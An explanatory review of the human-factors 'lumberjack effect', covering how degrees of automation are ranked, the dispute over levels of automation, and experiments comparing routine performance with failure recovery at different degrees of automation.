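# The trade-off between routine performance and failure recovery as automation increases

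## The claim and the background it needs

The lumberjack effect is the claim that the more of a task automation takes over, the better person and machine perform together while the automation works, and the worse they perform when it fails. Automation here means machines or software that do part of a task a person could do. The claim comes from human factors, the field that studies how people work with technical systems, and grew out of research on pilots and industrial plant operators.

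The name comes from a forestry image in which the higher the tree, the harder it falls. The research group of Christopher Wickens, a psychologist at Colorado State University, introduced the term. In *What lumberjacks have to do with human-automation interaction*, Wickens (2021) compares working automation to a standing tree and failing automation to a falling one. The tree's height represents the degree of automation, a ranking based on which parts of a task the machine does and how much of each part it does.

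The main support for the claim is a 2014 meta-analysis, a statistical pooling of separate studies, of 18 experiments. It contained little on real operators in complex workplaces. Wickens, Onnasch and colleagues call this an obvious drawback in *Absence of DOA Effect But No Proper Test of the Lumberjack Effect* (2020), and accept that how far the effect holds in such settings is an open question.

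### A clinician and four versions of one system

Software that helps a clinician look after a hospital patient can be automated to different degrees. The simplest version alerts the clinician to abnormal symptoms. A more ambitious one also combines the symptoms into a diagnosis. The next also recommends a treatment, and the last adds an automated infusion pump that delivers the drug. Each version keeps the functions of the one before, so the degree of automation rises down the table.

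| What the system does | What the clinician still does | What remains to do if the system errs |
|---|---|---|
| Alerts to symptoms | Diagnoses, chooses a treatment, gives it | Notice the symptom that the system missed, then carry on as usual |
| Alerts and diagnoses | Chooses a treatment, gives it | Doubt the diagnosis, return to the symptoms and make a new one |
| Alerts, diagnoses and recommends a treatment | Accepts or rejects the recommendation, gives the treatment | Work out whether the diagnosis or the choice is wrong, and redo whatever depends on it |
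| Does all of this and runs the infusion pump | Watches the patient and the pump | Notice that the wrong drug or dose is already flowing, stop it, then diagnose, choose and treat by hand |

As automation takes over more of the clinician's routine work, correcting an error takes more work. The error may also be discovered later. A clinician who has to make the diagnosis will examine the patient anyway and may find the missed symptom. Once the pump is running, no remaining step requires that examination, and the patient is already receiving the drug when the clinician discovers the error.

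So far this is only a count of steps. A clinician with more steps to redo might still redo them all quickly and correctly, so only observation can show whether people do worse.

### What should rise and what should fall

Wickens and colleagues predict how four quantities change as the degree of automation goes up.

Routine performance is how well the person and the automation together do the task while the automation works as intended. It should rise as automation increases. For the hospital system, it could be the share of patients who get the right treatment, or the time until they get it, regardless of how much the clinician and the software each contributed.

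Workload is the mental demand of the task, and it should fall as automation increases. Researchers ask people to rate it, or they add a second task and see how well people manage it. A clinician who can also keep an eye on the next bed, for example, has capacity to spare. Of the four predictions, this one comes closest to being true by definition, since a machine that does more leaves a person less to do. But it can still be wrong, because watching and checking a machine is work too. In *Ironies of Automation*, the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge (1983) cites an experiment by Ephrath in which a computer aid made overall performance worse because the operators still made the decisions themselves and also had to check the computer.

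Situation awareness is knowing the current state of the task and the automation, what that state means and what will happen next. These correspond to the three levels in a model by the human factors researcher Mica Endsley: perception, understanding and prediction. For example, the clinician sees that the patient's blood pressure has dropped, understands that the drug is the cause, and expects a further drop if the pump keeps running. Situation awareness should fall as automation increases. Wickens, in *Black Swans, Complacency and Automation Bias*, gives two reasons: people look less at a process that a machine is handling, and they lose track of what the machine is doing. This loss builds up while everything is still going well, so a hospital that looked only at its routine results would not detect it.

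Failure performance, or how well people do the task when the automation stops or gives wrong output, should also fall. If the pump stops, the clinician knows at once that they have to take over, and researchers call how well they then do the task return-to-manual performance. But the clinician first has to notice the error if the pump keeps running at the wrong dose.

Wickens connects the last two predictions by explaining that people handle the failure worse because they knew less about the situation when it happened. But Wickens describes the loss of awareness in the meta-analysis as weak, though statistically significant, and warns that its correlation with poor handling of failures does not prove that one causes the other.

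None of the four predictions specifies the shape of a curve. Failure performance might decline steadily from the alerting version to the pump, or stay level for most of the way and then drop. The difference would matter a good deal to a hospital deciding which version to buy.

### Three claims that people run together

Much of what people write about automation and its failures mixes three claims:

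- Automation helps on average.
- People often handle failures of automation badly.
- People handle failures worse the more of the task was automated.

Hardly anyone disputes that automation helps on average. As Wickens remarks, nobody would use it otherwise. Plenty of evidence, much of it from accidents, also supports the claim that people often handle its failures badly. Wickens's examples include the Three Mile Island nuclear accident and the 2013 crash of an Asiana airliner on its approach to San Francisco.

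Both of those could be true even if the claim about degree is false. Clinicians might cope just as poorly when the alerting version misses a symptom as when the pump delivers the wrong drug. A hospital that had already decided to automate would then have good reason to choose the pump, because each added function would improve routine performance without making recovery from failures any worse. If people do cope worse at higher degrees of automation, the hospital has to weigh each gain against the poorer recovery. The term "lumberjack effect" refers only to this combination, in which a higher degree of automation improves routine performance and worsens recovery from failures.

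Accident reports are weak evidence for the trade-off. Each accident involves one system at one degree of automation, so investigators cannot see how the same crew would have handled the same problem with less automation.

Specialists also blur this distinction. Endsley (2023), in *Ironies of artificial intelligence*, summarises the lumberjack effect as better performance in routine situations and possibly more catastrophic outcomes in non-routine ones, which leaves out the degree of automation. According to Endsley's "automation conundrum", in the same paper, the more automation a system has, and the more reliable that automation is, the less likely its operators are to have the critical information and to be able to take over. This includes degree but combines it with reliability, although the two can vary independently. *Towards a Theory on Process Automation Effects* (2025), which covers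 business process automation, is closer to the original claim. In its account, routine performance improves as the level of automation rises, while people get worse at monitoring and at reacting to failures.

### What a test has to contain

To show the effect, an experiment must measure performance at two or more degrees of automation, in both routine operation and failure. This takes at least four measurements, and Wickens draws the "generic lumberjack" as four data points.

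An invented example shows why all four are necessary. Suppose clinicians choose the right treatment for 85 of 100 patients with the diagnosing version and for 95 with the recommending version when the software is correct. When its diagnosis is wrong, they get 70 right with the diagnosing version and 50 with the recommending one. This pattern is a lumberjack effect. If the experimenters had tested only the recommending version, they would have learned from the fall from 95 to 50 that a failure hurts performance, which they could have guessed. If they had tested both versions but only in failure, the difference between 70 and 50 might simply mean that the recommending version is bad software with no routine benefit.

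The trade-off is real only if performance during failures declines as automation increases. The tree analogy can mislead slightly here. If both failure figures were 60, the drop from routine to failure would still be larger with the recommending version (35 patients against 25), and one could say that the taller tree fell further. But clinicians would do no worse in a failure than they did with less automation, and the whole difference would come from better routine results.

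Wickens and colleagues add a further condition, that the automation itself must fail. If a patient suddenly deteriorates while the software works perfectly, the clinician still has the software's help in the emergency, and more help may well improve the response.

Their own meta-analysis had less strict inclusion criteria. It included studies that varied the degree of automation and measured routine performance along with either failure performance or situation awareness, so a study did not need all four measurements.

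### Where the claim came from

In the 1970s, as on-board computers took over more of the pilot's job, researchers asked whether a person notices trouble sooner at the controls or while watching an autopilot. The first answers conflicted. Wickens and Kessel (1977), in *The Effects of Participatory Mode and Task Workload*, describe an experiment by Young in which people who only watched took two to five times as long to detect a sudden change in the system's behaviour as people steering it. Ephrath found the opposite in a simulated landing, where monitors missed fewer failures and caught them faster, and attributed this largely to the effort of flying by hand. A review by MITRE, a US non-profit research organisation, reports that Ephrath and Curry concluded in 1977 that the mode of control affected detection independently of workload, which complicates that explanation.

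Wickens and Kessel studied this with five participants, who either kept a cursor on a moving target by hand or watched an autopilot do it. The experimenters occasionally changed how the cursor responded to control. People at the controls detected the changes faster, though slightly less accurately. Wickens and Kessel attributed the faster detection to people feeling their own hand movements shift as they adapted to the change, a cue that people watching the autopilot lacked.

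Every participant in that experiment had practised both roles, so steering could have taught them skills that helped them monitor. Kessel and Wickens therefore trained separate groups in a follow-up experiment, reported in *The Internal Model*. The people in control were now both faster and more accurate, and their lead on a combined score was roughly five times as large as before. Some of the groups then swapped roles. Those who had steered first monitored better than people who had only monitored, whereas monitoring first helped people steer only briefly, if at all. The journal version, *The Transfer of Failure-Detection Skills between Monitoring and Controlling Dynamic Systems* (Kessel and Wickens, 1982), reports the same pattern for 18 participants.

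These experiments suggest that handing a task to a machine can make a person slower to notice trouble. They compared manual control with a single automated condition, so they do not show whether more automation is worse than less. The system that the autopilot was steering changed, but the autopilot itself never failed, and the studies would not meet the condition that Wickens and colleagues set four decades later.

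Bainbridge widened the question from noticing trouble to dealing with it. Writing mainly about process plants, she argued that a designer who tries to eliminate the human operator still leaves that operator every task the designer could not work out how to automate. The main ones are monitoring the machine and taking over when it goes wrong, and automation prepares operators poorly for these tasks. Their manual skills fade without use. They also need time to learn what the plant is currently doing, which they don't have when they must take over in an emergency. Bainbridge noted that manual operators would come into the control room 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for the process.

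Bainbridge's "final irony" is that the most successful automated systems, those that rarely need a person to step in, may need the greatest investment in operator training. This is close to the lumberjack effect, but it concerns how rarely people must step in, whereas the lumberjack effect concerns how much of the task is automated. Bainbridge also drew on other people's studies and industrial practice rather than an experiment of her own. Looking back after 40 years, Endsley judges that Bainbridge's observations still hold and extends them to artificial intelligence.

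To turn this into a claim about degree, researchers needed a way to rank automated systems. In 2000 Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens published a scheme that sorts automation by the part of the task it supports and by how much of that part it does. Wickens and colleagues later combined these two measures into a single ranking, the degree of automation, and used it to test the lumberjack effect in 2014.

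## How degrees of automation are defined and ranked

The 2000 scheme built on a scale for underwater robots from Sheridan and Verplank (1978). *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators* reviewed how people remotely control undersea vehicles and their mechanical arms. No machine of the time could do this work alone, so engineers had to decide how to divide it between an operator and a computer.

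### Levels of authority

Sheridan and Verplank's scale has ten levels, ranging from a person making every decision to the computer doing the whole job and determining whether anyone is told. The table applies some of the levels to a collision aid, a cockpit system that helps a pilot avoid other aircraft.

| Level | What the computer does | A collision aid at this level |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | Works out the options | Lists manoeuvres that would avoid the other aircraft |
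| 4 | Selects one action, which the person is free to ignore | Advises a climb |
| 5 | Carries out the action if the person approves | Climbs once the pilot presses a button |
| 6 | Announces the action and leaves time to stop it | Climbs after ten seconds unless the pilot cancels |
| 7 | Acts, then always informs the person | Climbs, then reports the climb |
| 8 | Acts, and informs the person only on request | Climbs, and reports it if the pilot asks |

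The steps between levels differ in kind. Moving from level 5 to level 6 changes the default, so that if the pilot is looking elsewhere, the aircraft climbs instead of doing nothing. Moving from level 7 to level 8 changes only the information the pilot gets about what the aircraft does.

The scale also covers little besides choosing and carrying out an action. A display that picks out the dangerous aircraft in heavy traffic does much of the pilot's work but has no obvious place among the ten levels.

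Endsley and Kaber (1999) covered more of the task in *Level of automation effects on performance, situation awareness and workload in a dynamic control task*. Designers had usually given a job either to the person or to the machine. Endsley and Kaber were interested in intermediate arrangements, which might keep operators involved enough to know what was going on. They split a task into four functions: monitoring its state, generating options, selecting one, and implementing it. Each of their ten levels assigns every function to the person, the computer or both.

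| Level | Monitoring | Generating | Selecting | Implementing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Manual control | Person | Person | Person | Person |
| 3. Batch processing | Both | Person | Person | Computer |
| 4. Shared control | Both | Both | Person | Both |
| 6. Blended decision making | Both | Both | Both | Computer |
| 7. Rigid system | Both | Computer | Person | Computer |
| 10. Full automation | Computer | Computer | Computer | Computer |

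Some steps up the numbered levels increase the computer's role in one function and reduce it in another. From batch processing to shared control, the computer gains a share in generating options but no longer implements them alone. From blended decision making (level 6) to the rigid system (level 7), it takes over generating options entirely, but selecting among them goes back to the person. Calling level 7 "more automated" than level 6 therefore assumes that generating options counts for more than selecting among them, which may be right, though the table doesn't establish it.

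### Stages, each with its own levels

Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens (2000), in *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation*, wanted to give designers an objective basis for deciding what to automate and how far. They divided a task into four stages, which follow the steps by which a person handles information:

1. Acquiring information, such as detecting nearby aircraft and filtering out the irrelevant ones.
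2. Analysing it, such as predicting which aircraft will come too close.
3. Selecting an action, such as choosing to climb.
4. Carrying the action out, such as flying the climb.

Each stage has its own levels, so a system no longer has a single number but a profile, which might be high on acquisition and analysis, low on selection and zero on implementation. The stages are largely independent. In a hospital, software could make the whole diagnosis and a doctor could choose the treatment unaided, or a doctor could make the diagnosis and software could choose the treatment from it. Some combinations are impossible, however, because a machine with full authority to decide on an action and act on that decision must also be able to carry the action out. Researchers use as many levels per stage as their system needs.

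Analysis, such as predicting a collision course, is right or wrong, even if nobody knows which at the time. Selecting an action, such as advising a pilot to climb, also depends on how much delay or fuel use is acceptable to avoid a small risk. A pilot might agree with the prediction but reject the advice, so automation that selects actions can look mistaken to its user more often than automation that only analyses.

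### Turning a profile into a rank

In the 2014 meta-analysis, Wickens and colleagues used three postulates to turn these profiles back into a single order, the degree of automation. Each postulate applies only when everything else about the two systems is equal:

- A higher level within a stage is more automation.
- A later stage is more automation.
- It follows that higher levels combined with a greater number of automated stages are also more automation.

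The later-stage postulate is less obvious than the one about levels, because an aid that only chose manoeuvres would not clearly do more work than one that only found threats. But systems that automate a late stage usually automate the earlier ones too, which makes the postulate easier to accept. The hospital software that makes recommendations, for example, also makes the diagnosis.

In the 2021 talk, Wickens reduces the four stages to two, situation assessment ("what's going on") and decision, and describes a low and a high level of each for a collision aid. At the low level of assessment, the aid displays all nearby traffic, and at the high level it displays only the aircraft most likely to be a threat. At the low level of decision, it offers possible manoeuvres, and at the high level it picks one and commands it. These four versions illustrate the four kinds of comparison in the meta-analysis.

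| What differs | Aid A | Aid B | More automation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Level only | Displays all nearby traffic | Displays only the likeliest threat | B |
| Stage only | Displays all nearby traffic | Offers "climb or turn left" | B |
| Both, in the same direction | Displays all nearby traffic | Commands "climb" | B |
| Both, in opposite directions | Displays only the likeliest threat | Offers "climb or turn left" | Cannot be ranked |

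When the aids differ only in level, both help the pilot see the traffic, but B also compares the aircraft. When they differ only in stage, both leave most of the work to the pilot, but B helps the pilot choose a manoeuvre. The command to climb ranks higher than the plain traffic display in both level and stage.

The last pair cannot be ranked because each aid does something the other does not. Aid A searches for the threat and leaves the pilot to decide what to do about it. Aid B helps the pilot make that decision, but the pilot still has to find the threat. If B also displayed only the most likely threat, it would do everything A does and more, so it would rank higher.

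One could try to rank the two aids with points. Suppose assessment scores 1 and decision 2, while a low level scores 1 and a high level 2. A, the high-level assessment aid, and B, the low-level decision aid, then both total 3. If stages count double, A scores 4 and B scores 5. If levels count double instead, A scores 5 and B scores 4. The ranking depends on the weights, and Wickens and colleagues doubt that anyone has measured such weights or could.

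Only one of the six pairs among these four versions has this problem, but the share grows with a finer grid. If there are four stages with three levels each, and each aid occupies a single cell, 18 of the 66 pairs have it.

Wickens and colleagues report that none of the 18 studies in their meta-analysis made such a comparison. This is hard to reconcile with one of those studies, Endsley and Kaber's 1999 experiment, whose scale has neighbouring levels where one function becomes more automated and another less. Wickens and colleagues seem to have ranked the levels in that experiment using both the three postulates and the order Endsley and Kaber gave them.

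### What an ordinal scale permits

The degree of automation is an ordinal scale, so it ranks systems without measuring the distance between them. Researchers can use it to examine whether performance tends to rise or fall as the degree increases, and the meta-analysis used a statistic that requires only the ranking.

Researchers cannot subtract or average the ranks, or compare them between experiments. In the meta-analysis, manual work has rank 0 and the least automated condition in each experiment has rank 1, however automated it is. Rank 2 might therefore be a modest display in an aviation study and a full autopilot in a robotics study.

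The shape of the trade-off also can't be determined without knowing how far apart the degrees of automation are. Suppose pilots using three aids of increasing degree resolve 80, 78 and 50 of every 100 conflicts when the aid fails. If we assume the aids are equally spaced, performance falls slightly and then sharply. But if the step from the second aid to the third adds 14 times as much automation as the step from the first to the second, the same results lie on a straight line.

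Whatever the spacing between the three aids, the third is the worst in failure, and most of the loss occurs somewhere between the second and the third. This is enough for someone choosing among the three, but not for a designer who wants to build a fourth halfway between the last two, because the scale ranks the aids but doesn't measure the distances between them. Wickens and colleagues list this among the limits of their analysis and say that a scale with real distances would need much more controlled experimental work.

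### The dispute over levels

In 2018 the *Journal of Cognitive Engineering and Decision Making* published a special issue on models of how people and automation interact, much of it a debate about whether levels of automation are useful to designers. Kaber, co-author of the 1999 scale, wrote the opening article. EE World's *Researchers challenge the levels of automation framework in automated vehicles* lists some of the conceptual criticisms in it, including that levels do not identify who is responsible for the outcome and that they address the wrong design question.

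Kaber nevertheless wanted to keep levels and describe them better. Kaber later explained in *Some recent advances in human-automation interaction design methods and future research directions* (2019) that a useful level should come with an account of how it affects people's performance, workload and situation awareness, both in normal operation and outside it. As an example, Kaber added this kind of detail to the driving levels published by SAE, an engineering standards body.

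Gyrd Skraaning and Greg Jamieson, who have spent some twenty years on realistic simulator studies of process control, thought this would make matters worse. *Levels of automation in human factors models for automation design* argues that levels predict little about performance in complex work, and that finer levels need data that nobody has or is likely to collect. Even with only three levels (manual, low and high) for each of the four stages, there are 81 possible profiles, and a designer would need to know how people behave with each one in the particular work setting. Jamieson and Skraaning suspect that the concept itself is faulty, in which case more data would not help.

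Several airlines began with policies that defined levels of cockpit automation as a simple hierarchy. According to a report for the US Federal Aviation Administration, some of them dropped the hierarchy after using it, because pilots switch the autopilot, automatic throttle and other features on and off independently. A pilot may steer by hand while the computer manages the engines, or manage the engines while the computer steers. Neither of these ordinary arrangements is plainly more automated than the other, so a simple hierarchy cannot rank them.

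Their other example, from oil drilling, is weaker. At a 2014 workshop, a software architect from the oilfield company Schlumberger reported that an industry group had considered both the 1978 and the 1999 scales over five or six meetings, and asked whether anyone present found the concept useful. Nobody did. This was only one room of engineers, and the SAE levels are a counterexample, since a whole industry adopted them. Jamieson and Skraaning reply that SAE's levels are a negotiated simplification that had not yet been shown to be useful in practice. They note that the scheme leaves out automatic emergency braking and lane-keeping assistance, although both intervene in the driving it is meant to classify.

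Christopher Miller, another contributor, objected to dividing a continuous range of arrangements into a few levels. In Kaber's summary, Miller accepted that discrete levels can reveal some causal links between automation and performance, but said they omit details designers need. For example, two collision-avoidance aids might sit at the same level because both advise a climb, but the pilot's job is quite different if one lets the pilot ask why and propose a turn instead, while the other only repeats the advice. Miller wanted designers to pay more attention to how people and machines negotiate who does what, and to the shared understanding this requires.

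Wickens (2017) defends the approach in *Automation Stages & Levels, 20 Years After*, arguing that some of Kaber's concerns can be answered by simplifying the trade-off model in some respects and elaborating it in others. The two-stage collision aid is one such simplification. It makes the scheme easier to apply, but even a grid of four cells still contains a pair that cannot be ranked.

In Kaber's account, Endsley still found levels useful but wanted a model that covers more of what a designer controls. Endsley's slides in *Situation awareness and the future of automation* present the resulting model of how people oversee autonomous systems. The level of autonomy, from fully manual to fully automated, is one design choice in the model, alongside which functions to automate and when. Interface design is another factor.

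The defenders' most practical argument was that designers have nothing better. Jamieson and Skraaning answer that the lack of a replacement does not make a poor predictor a good one. That is true, but designers still need somewhere to start. Sheridan, who helped create the original scale, doubted that anyone could make a science of dividing work between people and machines. EE World quotes Sheridan as expecting the design of large systems to remain mostly a matter of experience, art and trial and error.

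Most of these objections concern the use of levels to guide design, which requires far more of them than an experiment on the lumberjack effect does. An experimenter can build two versions of one system so that the second does everything the first does and more, which makes their order clear. A hospital choosing between two suppliers cannot arrange this. If one product makes the diagnosis and leaves the treatment to the doctor, while the other suggests treatments for the doctor's diagnosis, the degree of automation can't be used to predict which will leave the doctor worse off when it fails.

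## Experiments that compare lower and higher degrees of automation

### A robotic arm with the wrong destination

Li, Wickens and colleagues (2014) came close to the ideal test of the lumberjack effect by having 36 participants steer a robotic arm in a simplified simulator. Astronauts use such arms to move loads in space. Steering one takes a lot of training because the operator has to work out the arm's position from three camera views while keeping it clear of obstacles.

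Wickens describes the three conditions in the 2021 talk. In the manual condition, people steered the arm to a set of coordinates themselves. At the low degree of automation, an orange line on the screen showed the path to follow, so they could see when the arm strayed from it. At the high degree, an autopilot moved the arm along the orange line while they watched. The high-degree condition was clearly more automated than the low-degree one because it included the same line and added the autopilot.

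Participants practised for several hours with automation that made no mistakes, and the first six of seven trials also went as planned. On the seventh, the coordinates were wrong in all three conditions and led towards a table. People steering by hand received these coordinates, the orange line ran to the wrong place, and the autopilot followed that line. The system that normally warned people when the arm was too close to a hazard also failed.

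While the automation worked, each increase in its degree made people faster and more accurate and lowered their workload. When it failed on the seventh trial, the arm hit the table or entered a forbidden zone most often in the autopilot condition. The guidance line, which had clearly helped on the earlier trials, did little harm compared with steering by hand. Li and colleagues concluded that a medium stage of automation seems preferable because it gives enough support in routine work and helps avoid a catastrophe when the automation fails.

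Collisions could happen more easily in the autopilot condition, however, because the arm would reach the table if the person did nothing, whereas someone steering by hand had to move it there. The results therefore reflect both how much the machine could do unsupervised and how closely people were watching it. Collisions matter to a designer whatever their cause, but they can't show on their own that the autopilot made people less attentive. To examine attention, Wickens and colleagues also built a model of where operators look.

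The accounts differ slightly on what failed. Li and colleagues describe scenarios in which either the path-control or the hazard-avoidance automation failed, whereas Wickens describes both failing together on the seventh trial. If both failed, only the operator could stop the arm. That would make the seventh trial an unusually hard case, since real equipment would rarely lose both protections at once.

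### Wrong advice in the cockpit and the command post

Ice can build up on an aircraft's wings or on its tailplane, the small horizontal surface at the back, and a pilot has to respond differently to each. Sarter and Schroeder (2001) tested pilots with no aid, with an aid that showed where the ice was, and with one that also showed what to do about it. The participants were commercial pilots, which is rare in this research.

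*Human Performance Consequences of Automated Decision Aids* (Manzey, Reichenbach and Onnasch, 2012) reports that both aids considerably increased the number of correct decisions when their information was accurate. When it was inaccurate, pilots did worse than with no aid. Most of their errors came from following the aid even though the feel of the aircraft contradicted it. The gap in performance between accurate and inaccurate information was larger for the aid that also recommended a response.

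That larger difference does not quite establish a lumberjack effect, which depends on how the two aids compare when both are wrong. The experiment does show that either aid could leave experienced pilots worse off than having no aid, even when they had other evidence of the problem.

Rovira, McGarry and Parasuraman (2007) tested four automated aids in a military command and control task that required fast, accurate decisions. One aid only supplied information. The other three supported the decision itself at increasing levels, and the highest recommended a single best choice. All four aids improved performance when they were correct, but incorrect aids made people's decisions less accurate than they were without any aid, and accuracy fell most with a high level of decision support.

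Manzey and colleagues describe the loss as relative to unaided work. That baseline is the same for every aid, so a larger loss means worse decisions. This makes the result stronger evidence for the lumberjack effect than the icing study. The experiment also varied both the stage of automation and the level within the decision stage.

### Doing without the automation

Other experiments took the automation away altogether and measured return-to-manual performance.

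Endsley and Kiris (1995) had participants use an expert system, software that reasons from stored rules, to help with a navigation task. When the system failed, participants took longer to decide on their own. The slowdown was greatest in a group whose system could act once they agreed to its choice. Poorer situation awareness accompanied the slower decisions. The reported harm was delay, which could matter far more in an emergency than in planning a route.

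*Level of automation effects on performance, situation awareness and workload* (Endsley and Kaber, 1999), which used the ten-level scale from the previous section, suggests that how much automation harms failure recovery depends on which function the machine takes over. Automation that carried out actions helped people most, but only under normal conditions. People recovered worse from a failure when they had not been carrying out the actions themselves.

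Automating the choice between options, by contrast, barely improved performance, but it lowered workload and raised situation awareness, contrary to the prediction that awareness falls as automation increases. Having a person and a computer generate options together was worse than leaving the task entirely to either. These results are hard to fit on a single scale of automation, because two systems that give the computer an equally large role could leave people with quite different problems.

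### Four ways to run a life-support system

Manzey and colleagues measured how the same people responded to a wrong diagnosis and how they returned to manual work. Fifty-six engineering students supervised a simulated life-support system for a space capsule, which normally kept oxygen, pressure and other conditions within their target ranges by itself. When a valve stuck or a sensor broke, an alarm came on, and the operator had to identify the fault and order the right repair. The repair took 60 seconds, during which the operator or the automation had to keep the affected system stable.

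The researchers divided the students into four groups of 14:

- The manual group did everything by hand.
- The diagnosis group had an aid that named the fault.
- The advice group had an aid that also listed the actions to take.
- The execution group had an aid that also carried out those actions once the student confirmed them.

After a day of training, the students worked through five 40-minute blocks, each with six faults. Everyone worked by hand in the first block, and the three aided groups used their aids in the next three blocks. The fourth block ended with a seventh fault, which the aids misdiagnosed. In the last block everyone worked by hand again, so the researchers could compare it with the first. The researchers had told the aided groups that the aid was reliable but imperfect, and warned them to check its diagnoses before ordering repairs.

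| Measure | Manual | Diagnosis | Advice | Execution |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct diagnoses, aid working | 91% | About 100% | About 100% | About 100% |
| Time to identify a fault, aid working | Slower than with an aid | 28.3 s | 28.5 s | 20.9 s |
| Time oxygen was off target, aid working | Longer than with an aid | 142.5 s | 137.6 s | 103.1 s |
| Wrong diagnosis at the seventh fault | 1 of 14 | 6 of 14 | 7 of 14 | 5 of 14 |

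The routine results mostly followed the prediction. Every aid helped, and the execution aid helped most. It kept oxygen on target for longer, as expected, because it was the only aid that helped control the system. Students who used it also reported the largest drop in workload and immediately got better at a side task, remembering to record carbon dioxide levels every minute. The other aided groups improved at this more slowly. The degree of automation made no difference to another side task, clicking an icon as soon as it appeared.

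The execution group also identified faults about eight seconds faster than the other two aided groups, although all three received the same diagnosis. Participants in the execution group seem to have accepted it more quickly. For the most complicated faults, they checked less, often skipping the control actions needed to tell two similar faults apart.

Yet they followed the wrong diagnosis no more often than the others. The execution group made the fewest errors, but only by one or two people, which means little. All three aids did badly compared with manual work. Of the 42 aided students, 18 followed the wrong diagnosis, while 13 of the 14 working by hand got it right. This is clear evidence that an aid can mislead people, but it is no evidence that a higher degree of automation makes the problem worse.

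With 14 people per group, the experiment could easily have missed a moderate effect. If 10 people in one group had followed the wrong diagnosis and only five in another, the difference would have narrowly missed the usual threshold for statistical significance. The error rate can also vary a lot for other reasons. In two earlier experiments with a similar system and only one kind of aid, 21% of participants followed a wrong diagnosis in one and 75% in the other.

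A requirement to look at the evidence would not have prevented most of these errors either. Eleven of the 18 students who followed the wrong diagnosis had opened every reading they needed to discover the mistake. Students who noticed the mistake spent longer on each reading than they had when the aid was right, while those who missed it read at their usual pace.

The results from the fifth block offer some support for the lumberjack effect. The diagnosis and advice groups kept oxygen on target by hand considerably better than in the first block. The execution group did slightly worse, having spent two hours letting the aid stabilise the system instead of practising. But the execution group's ability to diagnose faults had not suffered, even though the aid had also been making the diagnoses. All three groups identified faults faster than in the first block, and their accuracy had not changed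 significantly.

Manzey and colleagues call this evidence weak. They obtained a statistically significant result by combining the diagnosis and advice groups and comparing them with the execution group. It made sense to combine them because neither had received help with controlling the system, but the result therefore does not show whether the advice aid was riskier than the diagnosis aid. It suggests a disadvantage specific to automating the execution of actions, as in Endsley and Kaber's experiment.

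### Two related studies of process control

The same Berlin group also studied sleep loss. In *Human Performance Consequences of Automated Decision Aids in States of Sleep Loss*, Reichenbach, Onnasch and Manzey (2011) examined how the effects of decision aids depend on the degree of automation and on whether the operator is short of sleep. According to the ranks compiled for the 2014 meta-analysis, a higher degree of automation improved routine performance and worsened return-to-manual performance, which is the complete lumberjack pattern. Situation awareness, however, did not differ with degree. This counts against the idea that people recover worse because they have lost track of the situation, if the measure was sensitive enough to detect such a loss.

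Lorenz and colleagues (2002) had used essentially the same life-support simulation and found a result closer to the opposite. They compared an aid that diagnosed faults and recommended actions with one that also carried out those actions unless the operator vetoed them. When the aid failed completely, people who had worked with the more automated version managed better by hand. They had also spent more time checking its diagnoses.

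This may be because the aid always waited a fixed time for a veto before acting, so operators gained nothing by agreeing quickly and could use the wait to check. In the later Berlin experiment, the execution aid acted as soon as the student confirmed, which rewarded a quick decision. Acting unless vetoed ranks higher on Sheridan and Verplank's scale than acting after approval, but here it may have encouraged more careful supervision.

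The Lorenz result is an uncertain counterexample. Manzey and colleagues warn that differences in time pressure and strong practice effects make it hard to interpret, and they also describe it inconsistently. In their introduction, they present it as an advantage for the highest degree of automation, but in their discussion they describe the effects on return-to-manual performance as comparable to the impairment they found themselves.

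### Mixed and null results

More automation does not always improve routine performance. In *Task partitioning effects in semi-automated human–machine system performance* (Hancock, 2013), 12 pilots flew a simulator while also watching a panel of lights and gauges and attacking targets on the ground. Only the attacks were ever automated. With partial automation, the computer found and identified the target, but the pilot fired the weapon. With full automation, the computer also fired the weapon.

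Pilots responded to the lights and gauges faster with partial automation than with full automation, although Hancock had expected full automation to leave them more capacity for their other tasks. This may have been because they still had to watch the fully automated weapon but could no longer control it, which Hancock had suggested might be stressful. Pilots stayed closer to their flight path with either form of automation than when they did everything by hand.

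The experiment included failures but did not test recovery from them. In each automated trial, the computer chose the wrong weapon for the last of six targets. Hancock added these errors to keep pilots watching. Under full automation, the only data on the attacks came from asking pilots how many targets the system had correctly destroyed.

A 2022 experiment on supervising simulated drones produced a clearer null result. Participants worked at three degrees of automation (manual or low, medium, and high). The automation worked for one group and failed for the other. Performance differed by degree of automation and by whether it failed, but the interaction between the two was not statistically significant.

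An interaction here means that a failure harms performance more at one degree of automation than at another, as in the invented hospital example. A lumberjack effect should therefore produce an interaction.

An interaction may exist even if an experiment doesn't find one, because detecting an interaction usually takes more participants than detecting a simple difference. Failures may also have been less surprising in the drone experiment, because people in the failure group worked at every degree of automation and had reason to expect trouble by the second or third. In the robotic arm study, there was only one failure, after hours of faultless operation.

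Fitri Trapsilawati and colleagues (2021) tested an unexpected failure, but at only one degree of automation. They gave 48 people with air traffic control experience an aid that recommended how to keep two aircraft apart. After several blocks of correct advice, it recommended a manoeuvre that would bring one of the two too close to a third aircraft. Wickens, a co-author, reports that the aid greatly improved performance when its advice was correct and greatly harmed it at this first failure. The researchers did not test the failure of an aid that only detected conflicts, and Wickens acknowledges that the full experiment "remains to be done".

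### Students, short training and planned failures

Few of the people in these experiments were doing their own jobs. Jamieson and Skraaning point out that only four of the 18 studies in the 2014 meta-analysis used anyone other than students. One of the four tested military personnel on tasks outside their expertise, and another tested military personnel on an imagined future task that only partly matched their experience. The other two were the icing study, which tested commercial pilots, and a study of air traffic controllers. Hancock's pilots, whose experience ranged from under 100 to 5,500 flying hours, came mainly from civilian aviation, but their task was to attack targets.

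The participants' training was thorough by laboratory standards. Students in the Berlin experiment trained for 4.5 hours and had to pass a test on every fault before taking part. The robotic arm participants practised for several hours, whereas an astronaut receives hundreds of hours of training. Experienced operators might recognise a bad diagnosis that a student would accept, but they might also be less prepared to work without the automation if they have relied on it for years. The student results could therefore overstate or understate how much automation impairs failure recovery in a real workplace.

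Failures were also much more frequent than they would be in a system people use for critical work. The Berlin aid gave 18 correct diagnoses in the main experiment before its first wrong one. After faultless practice sessions, the robotic arm had six good trials before the bad one. Experimenters can't keep volunteers in a laboratory for the years that might pass between real failures, so even a surprising failure in an experiment follows a short period of success. Most participants in the Berlin and robotic arm studies also gave only one response to wrong output, which makes differences between small groups unreliable.

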